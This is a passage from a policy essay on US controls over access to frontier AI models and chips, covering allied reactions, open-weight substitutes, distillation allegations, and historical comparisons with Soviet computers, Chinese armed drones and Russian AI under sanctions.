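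A court defeat might not change much if developers cooperate anyway. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

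### What the cut-off cost

The order applied to allies as much as to China. Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026). India had joined Project Glasswing only weeks before. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says losing access set back allies' cyber capabilities, which is plausible for those that had begun using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems.

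The European Commission began assessing the practical effects and said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. An Indian official said that India would raise the matter through diplomatic channels (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). In Britain, a member of the House of Lords asked whether dependence on American companies had become a danger to national security. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, the minister who answered spoke about building up British AI but did not directly address the question.

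European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes several who want Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with Fable or Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by trade threats. Critics fear the Gulf states will do much the same.

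The day after the cut-off, the Beijing company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and its founder drew attention to how open it was. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that developers and businesses around the world were reassessing their dependence on American technology. But they could reassess without switching, and the usage figures don't show a clear effect from the cut-off.

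The best-known figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use many companies' models and switch between them easily. It counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens in the week of 7 September 2026, and American models 21.8 trillion. It was the twentieth week in a row that Chinese models had led, so their lead began in the week of 27 April, more than six weeks before the order.

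Price explains the shift better than fear of an order against foreigners. Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less, according to an OpenRouter employee quoted in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. American firms had less to fear from such an order, but they also moved to Chinese models. By mid-July, those models processed 58 per cent of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter, according to Fortune (2026).

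OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, according to Ramp, a company that tracks business spending (Fortune, 2026). On Vercel, another developer platform, open-weight models handled 56 per cent of tokens in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). None of these figures separates out governments, which are the most important customers here and buy slowly. If the order changed which models ministries chose, the effect would probably appear in contracts signed in 2027.

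### Model access in the UAE

The UAE has several kinds of access to American models, which differ in where the weights are stored. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build data centres and to give their citizens a customised ChatGPT. The UAE became the first partner later that month, when OpenAI announced its part in the Stargate campus and said the country would be the first to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

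In early 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE, adapted to the local dialect and limits on speech. Emirati law makes it a crime to insult the state or spread rumours online. A developer can make such a version by training an existing model further on selected examples, or by adding filters and instructions. The customer then has some say over what the system will discuss. OpenAI would still hold the weights, and could stop updating the local version or withdraw it.

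Some customers also want their requests processed inside the country. This requires a copy of the model there, because the chips that produce an answer must have the weights in their memory. Storing a customer's chats in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI offers some businesses, doesn't require a local copy. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it would begin processing requests to Copilot, its office assistant, inside the UAE for certain Emirati organisations in early 2026. Copilot relies heavily on OpenAI's models, so at least one capable model would have to be in the country, on machines that Microsoft runs.

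| Arrangement | What the buyer controls | What the developer can withdraw | Weights in the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT run from abroad | Its questions and the answers it saves | The account, at once | No |
| Local version of ChatGPT | Some rules on what it may discuss | The version and its updates | Only if it runs there |
| Copilot processed in the UAE | Where its data stay | The service and its updates | Yes, held by Microsoft |
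| Downloaded open-weight model | Everything | Only future versions | Yes, held by the buyer |

The American government has had few standing rules about this since it dropped its control on closed weights in November 2026. The June order shows that Washington can still step in with a letter to one company. But if the weights are already in Abu Dhabi, Washington can only order the company to delete them or stop using them, which it must do before anyone else takes control of the machines.

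A host government has some leverage because it can block the service. Italy's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and the service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. The UAE has only about 11 million people, so losing that market would not hurt OpenAI much. The UAE's investment in OpenAI and the data centres it is building probably give it more leverage. If the speech rules are part of the reported version, OpenAI has adapted its product to suit an authoritarian government, which is a modest example of the influence critics worry about. Nobody has published evidence that the UAE obtained this through threats, and companies adapt products to local law in most countries.

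Residents have the most to lose. Users tell a chatbot a good deal about themselves, and if the provider stores their conversations in the UAE, Emirati police and courts can more easily demand them. Closing the account later would not recover records the government already had.

### How access can become lasting capability

A customer that loses access to a model may still keep some of what it gained from using it. The model's outputs are the easiest of these gains to acquire. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to distil its abilities into their own models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress that month, but gave no comparable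 figures.

In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods, though not necessarily illegal ones, to build its K3 model with the help of Fable. According to Fortune (2026), Beijing calls claims of illicit distillation "groundless". Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because most of the evidence is in the logs of American companies that compete with the accused.

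Distillation seems to help developers, but it can't replace the rest of the work of training a model. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. This comparison understates the value of distilled answers, because developers use them mainly in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good data can make a large difference. But even in those stages, DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would contribute little.

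The dates also make the accusation about K3 harder to assess. Fable was available for three days in June and then not again until 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Either Moonshot worked very fast, or it had already built most of K3 and used Fable to improve it at the end, or the accusation concerns earlier Claude models.

Whatever a customer has distilled survives a cut-off, although without new answers the copy gradually falls behind.

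Stolen weights would be worth much more, because the thief would have the whole model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways an attacker might steal them and describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable states. RAND thought developers would need years, and help from governments, to reach that level. No American developer seems to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model. But the French company Mistral gave a customer a model for early testing, and in January 2024 one of the customer's employees leaked the weights, which shows the risk of placing weights on a customer's premises.

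Running the model on American-operated machines in the customer's country is safer than handing over a copy, but it may not be safe enough against the host government. Recent chips can encrypt data even while processing it. In 2025, academic researchers defeated this kind of protection on server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, but they needed physical access to the machine. An intelligence service would have that access if it seized the building, and might get it even without doing so. Serving customers from machines outside the country avoids giving it this opportunity, so in-country processing gives up some of the security that makes model access safer than selling chips.

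Finally, a country keeps its trained people. The UAE already has some at its Technology Innovation Institute, which trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon and published the weights. Engineers who have learned to train a model by doing it can do it again for another employer or with another supplier's chips. Employees who use ChatGPT at work learn to use it, and perhaps to build products around it, which is useful but won't help them much in developing a rival model. Access to models therefore gives a buyer much less of this expertise than chips do.

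### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. That month Anthropic extended the refusal to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

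Anthropic said that Chinese law can require such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, even if they operate abroad. It also said they could use Claude to build applications for the Chinese military, and could distil it to improve their own models. These reasons concern China and a few other states more than authoritarian government in general, and Anthropic serves customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

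The alleged distillation campaigns suggest that the worry behind the bar was justified, but also that a determined developer can use false accounts to get around a rule about ownership. The bar probably works better against ordinary companies, which want a contract, an invoice and support, than against the AI developers that Anthropic worries about most.

A bar like this also gives no leverage over anyone's conduct, because a Chinese-owned company can't regain access by behaving better, only by changing its owners. The bar is meant to withhold a capability, so it works only if the company can't get something as good elsewhere.

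### Are open-weight models a good enough substitute?

Any government can download a capable model for free, and a Chinese company will often prefer a Chinese one. On this view, Anthropic's ban gives up revenue and achieves little, and an American threat to cut off a Gulf government would also achieve little. Chinese models lag by a few months, which hardly matters for most office work. In WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, Eugene Cheah, who runs a company that serves open models, compares the choice to one between a Ferrari and a Honda.

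Downloading is also practical for a government that has some chips. The UAE's K2 Think model, which a state university and G42 released in 2025, began as an open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up 671 gigabytes and fit in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H200s. That server could handle an office, but serving a whole country would take thousands of chips. A state without them would have to rent compute, which the operator could cut off.

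The objection is weaker for the newest and most dangerous abilities. A government that wanted to find unknown flaws in its neighbours' software would greatly value getting Mythos several months early, because by the time an open model caught up, the neighbours could have used similar tools to repair many of those flaws. Pankit Desai, who runs an Indian cybersecurity company, drew a similar distinction about the June order when he told Das and Aryan that losing Fable would hardly matter but losing Mythos was a setback.

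The objection also assumes that open models would be just as good without access to closed ones. If distillation accounts for part of their quality, restricting access to Claude makes these free substitutes worse, or at least delays them. It is unclear how much distillation contributes, because developers on both sides have reasons to exaggerate it or play it down. The delay is probably some months at most, since Chinese developers also learn from published research.

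Chips and models therefore give Washington different kinds of leverage. If Washington cuts off chips, the buyer may not feel the harm for years, but it has few other suppliers. Washington can cut off a model in an evening, but most customers could switch to a slightly worse one within days or weeks. Defenders of licensing models would say that a buyer with access alone has little to bargain with and little it could take with it. Such a buyer also has less reason to make important concessions to Washington to keep its access, unless it needs the very best model.

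This could change if developers stop releasing open models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing their weights. Governments would keep the models they had downloaded, but these would soon be out of date. If the Chinese developers began to sell access instead, a Gulf state that had built its services on their models would depend on a Chinese company for the next version, and Beijing could order that company not to provide it.

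## States that were refused the technology

Three American refusals to sell technology had very different results. The Soviet Union copied the American computers it couldn't buy. Several Middle Eastern states that were refused American armed drones bought Chinese ones. Russia has developed AI since 2022 with stockpiled and smuggled chips and a good deal of Chinese technology. The United States doesn't refuse buyers at random, so none of these states is perfectly comparable to Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

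### Soviet computers

From 1949 the United States and its allies kept common lists of goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc without one another's consent. The lists, which they managed through a committee known as CoCom, covered advanced computers. Western governments licensed some smaller machines, especially during the détente of the 1970s, but held back the most powerful. Time magazine reported that the United States blocked the sale of a $13 million Cyber 76 computer after the Soviet Union had spent three years trying to buy it. The Soviet Union said it wanted the machine for a weather-forecasting system sponsored by the United Nations.

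Soviet engineers had designed their own computers since about 1950, and some of these were good. But most models were incompatible, so a program written for one would not run on another. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, this problem grew as large enterprises and whole branches of industry began to install computers. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, offered a solution. It was a family of machines that differed in speed but ran the same programs.

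Soviet planners decided to copy the IBM System/360. They developed their version, called the Unified System or Ryad ("row"), with Eastern European allies. A US intelligence report published by the National Security Archive suggests that they wanted to save development time and make Eastern Europe less reliant on Western suppliers. It also suggests that they may have gambled that better relations with the West would help them acquire the know-how they lacked.

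The approximate dates at which comparable machines came into use or production give a rough measure of the lag:

| Soviet machine | Date | Western counterpart | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESM, an early experimental computer | 1951 | EDSAC, Britain | 1949 | 2 years |
| BESM-6, for scientific work | 1968 | CDC 6600 | 1964 | 4 years |
| First Ryad series | 1972 | IBM System/360 | 1965 | 7 years |
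| Second Ryad series | about 1978 | IBM System/370 | 1971 | 7 years |
| ES-1840, a personal computer | 1986 | IBM PC | 1981 | 5 years |

The lag grew in the 1960s and then stayed at about seven years for large office computers. Comparing dates understates the Soviet lag because it ignores speed, reliability and the number of machines. But the copies were useful, and the bloc made more than 15,000 of them over the life of the programme. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in an American computing journal, describes them as backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic importance.

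The controls' share of the lag depends partly on when the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM, which is disputed. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, notes that a senior Soviet official leaked the decision about ten years before the article, while the official history dates it to December 1969. If the official date is right, the bloc went from decision to first machine in under three years, and most of the seven-year lag came before the decision. If the leak is right, the bloc took about eight years to copy a design that IBM had developed and delivered in about four. A CIA study suggests something in between, with the final decision to follow IBM apparently made in 1969 but work on some models necessarily begun before that year.

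Another CIA report, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, found in the early 1970s that the programme was "in serious trouble" and at least three years behind schedule. Soviet planners knew about the Western controls when they set that schedule, so the delay is better evidence of trouble in Soviet industry than of the controls' effect. Soviet factories had output targets and customers who couldn't go elsewhere, so they had little reason to improve their products. Soviet industry also lagged behind the West in cars and telephones, which few Western governments would have objected to selling to the USSR.

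Export controls probably mattered more for the most powerful computers and for chipmaking equipment than for office computers. In 1988 East Germany displayed a one-megabit memory chip, about two years after Japanese companies had begun mass-producing theirs. Its engineers had relied partly on smuggled Western equipment, and the country never made the chip in large numbers. Central planning therefore probably explains more than half of the lag in office computers and a smaller share at the frontier, though nobody can precisely separate the effects of planning and export controls.

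The lag also limited Soviet military power less than one might expect. The armed forces had their own computer designers, and a missile system needs only a few computers, so it matters less if they are expensive and hard to maintain.

The United States once tried to use a computer sale to change Soviet conduct. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of a Sperry Univac computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, to protest the trials of dissidents. The dissidents went to prison anyway, and a French company took the order. America's allies agreed that powerful computers should not go to the Soviet military, but they had made no commitment to give up ordinary sales in protest at the trials.

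### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which began in 1987, is a voluntary agreement among governments that can supply missiles. Its strictest class, Category I, covers any missile or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. The regime was meant mainly to control missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, but Category I also covers the American Reaper, a large armed drone that flies slowly and returns to base.

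The United States turned down requests for drones from friendly governments. The UAE wanted armed drones, but in 2013 the United States offered it only an unarmed version of the Predator. In 2014 it refused to sell Jordan even that version. The State Department's policy of February 2015, which CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017) reprints, allowed armed sales in principle but kept the strong presumption against Category I exports and required buyers to promise lawful use.

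China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and it had two suitable drones to sell, the Wing Loong and the CH-4. They look much like American drones but carry less and cost far less. China says that its export models fall just below Category I, according to Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. The Wing Loong II carries 480 kilograms. The UAE had Wing Loongs by about 2013, and Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Jordan and Egypt all acquired Chinese armed drones over the next few years.

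There is fairly strong evidence that US refusals led Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt to buy Chinese armed drones. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) observes that of China's four main customers for armed drones (these three and Pakistan), only Pakistan is a major importer of Chinese weapons in general. The other three mostly bought from China what they couldn't get from the United States. If they had chosen Chinese drones mainly for their low price, they would probably have bought more of China's other weapons, which are often cheap too.

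#### Who acquired them

In *Who's prone to drone?*, the most thorough study of the subject, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) recorded when countries began to pursue armed drones and when they obtained them, using data from 1994 to 2019. They then tested statistically which characteristics of a country predicted either step, including the security threats it faced and whether it was a democracy.

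Threats such as terrorism only partly explain the spread of armed drones. From 1994 to 2010, a state's type of government made no significant difference to whether it sought or got them. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to do both. The study attributes this change partly to China's arrival as a willing seller.

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a Foreign Affairs article by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, reports that only three countries had armed drones before 2011: the United States, Britain and Israel. Another 18 obtained them by 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. The United States exported armed drones to one country in that period.

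CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concludes that American export limits did not significantly slow the spread of drones. That seems right for the years after 2011, but it seems to understate the limits' effect before then. The United States had an armed Predator in 2001, and for about a decade almost nobody else could get anything similar. Refusing to sell delayed other states until another supplier was ready, but had little effect afterwards. The study can't show what would have happened if Washington had sold. The Gulf states might have bought fewer Chinese drones, or they might have bought from both countries.

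#### What Washington lost

Arms sellers are usually said to gain leverage through spare parts. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) explains that the United States attaches conditions to its weapons and can enforce them by cutting off replacement parts and ammunition, while China sells without such restrictions. By refusing to sell drones to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Washington gave up this leverage over how those countries used drones. Both went on to carry out deadly drone attacks in Yemen and Libya, as Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) point out.

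American conditions might not have prevented these attacks. The Saudi-led coalition in Yemen killed thousands of civilians even though it flew American aircraft and dropped American bombs, which gave the United States this kind of leverage. The United States held back some munitions but was reluctant to ground a partner's air force. It therefore probably lost some influence over drones, but less than the argument about spare parts implies.

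The Chinese drones were also imperfect substitutes, so the United States still had something better to offer. In 2019 Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale after only a few years, and a US inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s fully fit for missions.

Under the first Trump administration, the United States began to offer armed drones to states it had previously refused. The administration loosened the export policy in 2018, and in 2020 it decided to treat slower drones as if they were outside Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime. That November it proposed to sell the UAE 18 Reapers in a $23 billion package that also included F-35 fighter jets. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021 after disagreements over its ties to Huawei and American conditions on how it could use the aircraft.

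The offer of F-35s and drones to the UAE directly tested whether a late offer could regain influence, and it mostly failed. The F-35 was the larger part of the package, so the drones don't fully explain the failure. But the UAE already had armed drones, so it could reject terms it disliked. Two years later, when the product was AI chips and China had few to sell, the Emirati company G42 gave up Huawei.

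### Russia since 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States announced it would refuse nearly all licences to export advanced electronics to Russia. The rules also covered foreign products made with American technology, and most of the countries that make such products adopted similar controls. That August, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send its best AI chips to Russia or China.

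Russia could not replace the Western chips it was refused. It hopes to be making chips by 2030 with a 65-nanometre process, which the leading manufacturers were using in about 2006. Sber, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, uses a mixture of stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and some Russian products that aren't yet competitive, according to Tom's Hardware.

#### Chips through third countries

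Some Western chips have got through. OSW's *A game of cat and mouse* (2025), a Polish study of sanctions evasion, says that while Iran, North Korea and China may help Russia partly for ideological reasons, other countries do so for profit. The clearest known case involving AI chips is Indian. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. That model holds eight AI chips, so a full set would come to:

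1,111 × 8 = 8,888 chips

Those 8,888 chips are about a fiftieth of ChinaTalk's central estimate for the number smuggled into China, but they would still be enough to run a large model for many users. According to *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026), one copy of Sber's latest flagship model needs 16 H100s, so 8,888 chips of that class could run about 550 copies.

Sber itself may also have used such chips. The GigaChat team's entry in MERA, a Russian ranking of language models, lists 32 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia began shipping the H100 after the sanctions started, so any in Russia probably arrived in breach of them. But the team may have used a data centre abroad.

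Smuggled hardware is expensive to rely on. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) explains that without the manufacturer's support, one fault could mean replacing a whole machine, so owners had to buy spares or risk losing part of their capacity.

#### How far behind GigaChat is

According to a January 2025 opinion article in The Moscow Times (2025), there was little sign that any models except American ones performed well, even in Russian. Sber's models have since improved a great deal, at least by its own measurements. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's published description of its previous flagship, reports that the model averaged 60.1 on 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek's V3.2 from late 2025. But on one test of command-line work, GigaChat scored less than half as much as DeepSeek.

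The newer GigaChat 4, which Sber released on 26 November 2026, shows the same unevenness. Sber reports a score of 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Anthropic reported the same score for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which would put Sber one year behind, but the test's problems have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. On DeepSWE, a test of longer programming jobs, GigaChat 4 scored 35 per cent, against 74 per cent for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Sber's press release, which Business Standard published as *Sber unveils next generation of GigaChat 4*, nevertheless describes the two models as equal at tasks that require independent action.

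Faisal notes that nobody outside Sber has tested GigaChat 4 yet, and that Sber did not compare it with the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3. Sber also did not compare it with the American frontier models.

German Gref, who runs Sber, puts the Russian lag behind China at about six months, and China's behind the United States at another six. His estimate of a year in total may be generous to his own product, but another Russian figure gives a similar answer. A Yandex executive, Valery Stromov, has said that investment in Western models is 20 to 30 times the investment in Yandex's Alice, according to ProKazan's *Сбер и Яндекс заявили об отставании российского ИИ от китайского на полгода*. If compute differs by the same factor, the formula used above for China gives:

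ln(20) ÷ ln(12.6) ≈ 1.2 years

ln(30) ÷ ln(12.6) ≈ 1.3 years

As in China's case, developers must also keep up with new methods, which is easier when others publish them. GigaChat 4, for example, uses an attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each word to the others) that DeepSeek developed and published. The lag is probably more than a year for long, independent tasks.

#### Sanctions or Russia's other problems

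Gref blames Russia's lag on compute alone, an explanation he has an obvious reason to prefer. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to older problems. Russian spending on research and development has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010, and the country scores badly in international comparisons of talent. The New York Times, as relayed by Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*, adds that specialists have emigrated and that the war absorbs money that might have gone to technology.

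Ukrainian drones also hit data centres belonging to Yandex and Sber in October 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia was already short of chips and electricity. SITA's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt* reports that the sites made up about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity. Russia has about 1.8 gigawatts in total, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China.

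Russia was behind before the sanctions too. In June 2022 Yandex published a language model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 800 Nvidia chips bought earlier, two years after OpenAI described its larger GPT-3. The lag therefore doesn't seem to have grown since 2022, though without sanctions it might have shrunk further. The sanctions have more clearly limited how much AI Russia can run.

#### What China supplies

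Most Russian companies don't need GigaChat to match the frontier, because they can download Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) attributes these models' growing popularity to their low cost and companies' ability to run them on computers in Russia. Even Rosneft, the state oil company, has said it is technically unfeasible to require models developed and trained only by Russian companies, according to ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*. Russia still plans to sell its own "sovereign AI" to other governments, according to Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad* (2026).

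Chinese chips are much harder to get. In May 2026 Gref said he hoped to use them for GigaChat, but Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) notes that Sber has to compete with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for Huawei's limited output. Beijing has gained some leverage over Russian AI because it could supply or withhold chips that Moscow can't easily get elsewhere. It has less power over the models, which Russian companies have already downloaded.

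#### Chips in weapons

The shortage that holds back GigaChat matters much less on the battlefield. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes an attack in the Zaporizhzhia region on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian drone with no link to its operator selected its own targets and killed three civilians. Dubow doesn't identify the drone's chip, but Ukrainian investigators have taken apart similar weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian drone, chose targets with the help of an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module mounted on a Chinese circuit board.

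Nvidia sells Jetson modules for robots, cameras and factory equipment. The most powerful Orin module has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,100, roughly a fourteenth of an H100's. Distributors around the world sell the modules to small businesses and students, and a smuggler can carry dozens in a suitcase. Export controls on data-centre chips were never likely to stop this use. The sanctions cover sales of Jetsons to Russia, but at most they seem to have made the modules more expensive and slower to arrive.

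### What made the difference

These outcomes seem to have differed mostly because of whether another supplier was ready, how hard the item was to make, and how many the buyer needed.

| | Soviet computers | Armed drones | Russian AI since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute supplier | Almost none for the best machines | China, from about 2011 | China for models, very little for chips |
| Difficulty of making it | High | Moderate | Very high for chips, lower for models |
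| Quantity needed | Thousands for the economy, few for weapons | A dozen or so | Thousands of chips, one copy of a model |
| What the refused state did | Copied the design, about seven years late | Bought elsewhere | Smuggled chips and borrowed models, perhaps a year behind |

The number of units a state needs probably deserves more attention than it gets. China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in about a decade, according to figures from the research institute SIPRI cited in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. An average of 14 drones each was enough to change how several of these countries fought, whereas 14 AI chips would not be enough to run GigaChat 4.

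#### Data-centre chips

In most respects, data-centre chips resemble the Soviet case. They are very hard to make, a country needs them in large numbers, and the few countries that control the supply broadly cooperate. Software ties customers to the market leader, as IBM's did. A state that has to copy also starts late each time, because it must wait for the product to exist.

The seven-year figure doesn't apply today, though. At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimates for AI hardware, a state seven years behind would now trail by a factor of about 13. China, the most likely imitator, also has competing private companies, demanding customers at home and trade with most of the world, all of which the Soviet Union lacked. If central planning caused much of the Soviet lag, China's should be shorter under equally strict controls. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are worse placed than the Soviet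 Union was because they have no chip industry to build on. They would have to wait, smuggle or buy from someone else.

Defenders of chip sales have most reason to cite the drone case, because it involves the same Gulf buyers and the same substitute supplier. The comparison is limited because Chinese factories could build enough Wing Loongs, which are light aircraft with a camera, a satellite link and missiles, for every customer without depriving their own air force, while Huawei can't yet meet demand for its chips in China. If Huawei becomes able to meet that demand, the drone precedent will be much more relevant, and the failed talks with the UAE suggest that an American offer made afterwards would have less influence.

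#### Models and small chips

AI models spread more easily than drones. Russian companies run good Chinese models on their own servers despite some of the world's strictest sanctions. Small chips for weapons are also easy to get, since each drone needs only one and civilian shops sell them.

An important difference from drones is that AI models may become outdated faster. A Wing Loong drone that was good enough in 2015 was still useful against a militia in 2020, but a year-old model may be a poor defence against cyberattacks by a rival with a new one.

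#### A refused Gulf state

Russia is the only one of these cases that concerns AI itself, but a refused Gulf state would be in a very different position. Russia had Yandex, Sber and many good engineers before 2022, and few Gulf companies have comparable experience training models. But the Gulf states have more money to spare, can recruit foreigners and could rent compute in countries that Russia can't use. They also trade freely with the countries through which smuggled chips pass, so a large order would be easier to hide.

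A Gulf state would also have more to lose from smuggling chips than Russia did. Russia was already at war with an American partner and its banks were under sanctions, so breaking one more export rule did it little further harm. Qatar hosts an American air base, and the UAE depends on American air defence. Either could probably obtain several thousand smuggled H100s, but getting caught would endanger these military ties, which matter more to it than the chips.
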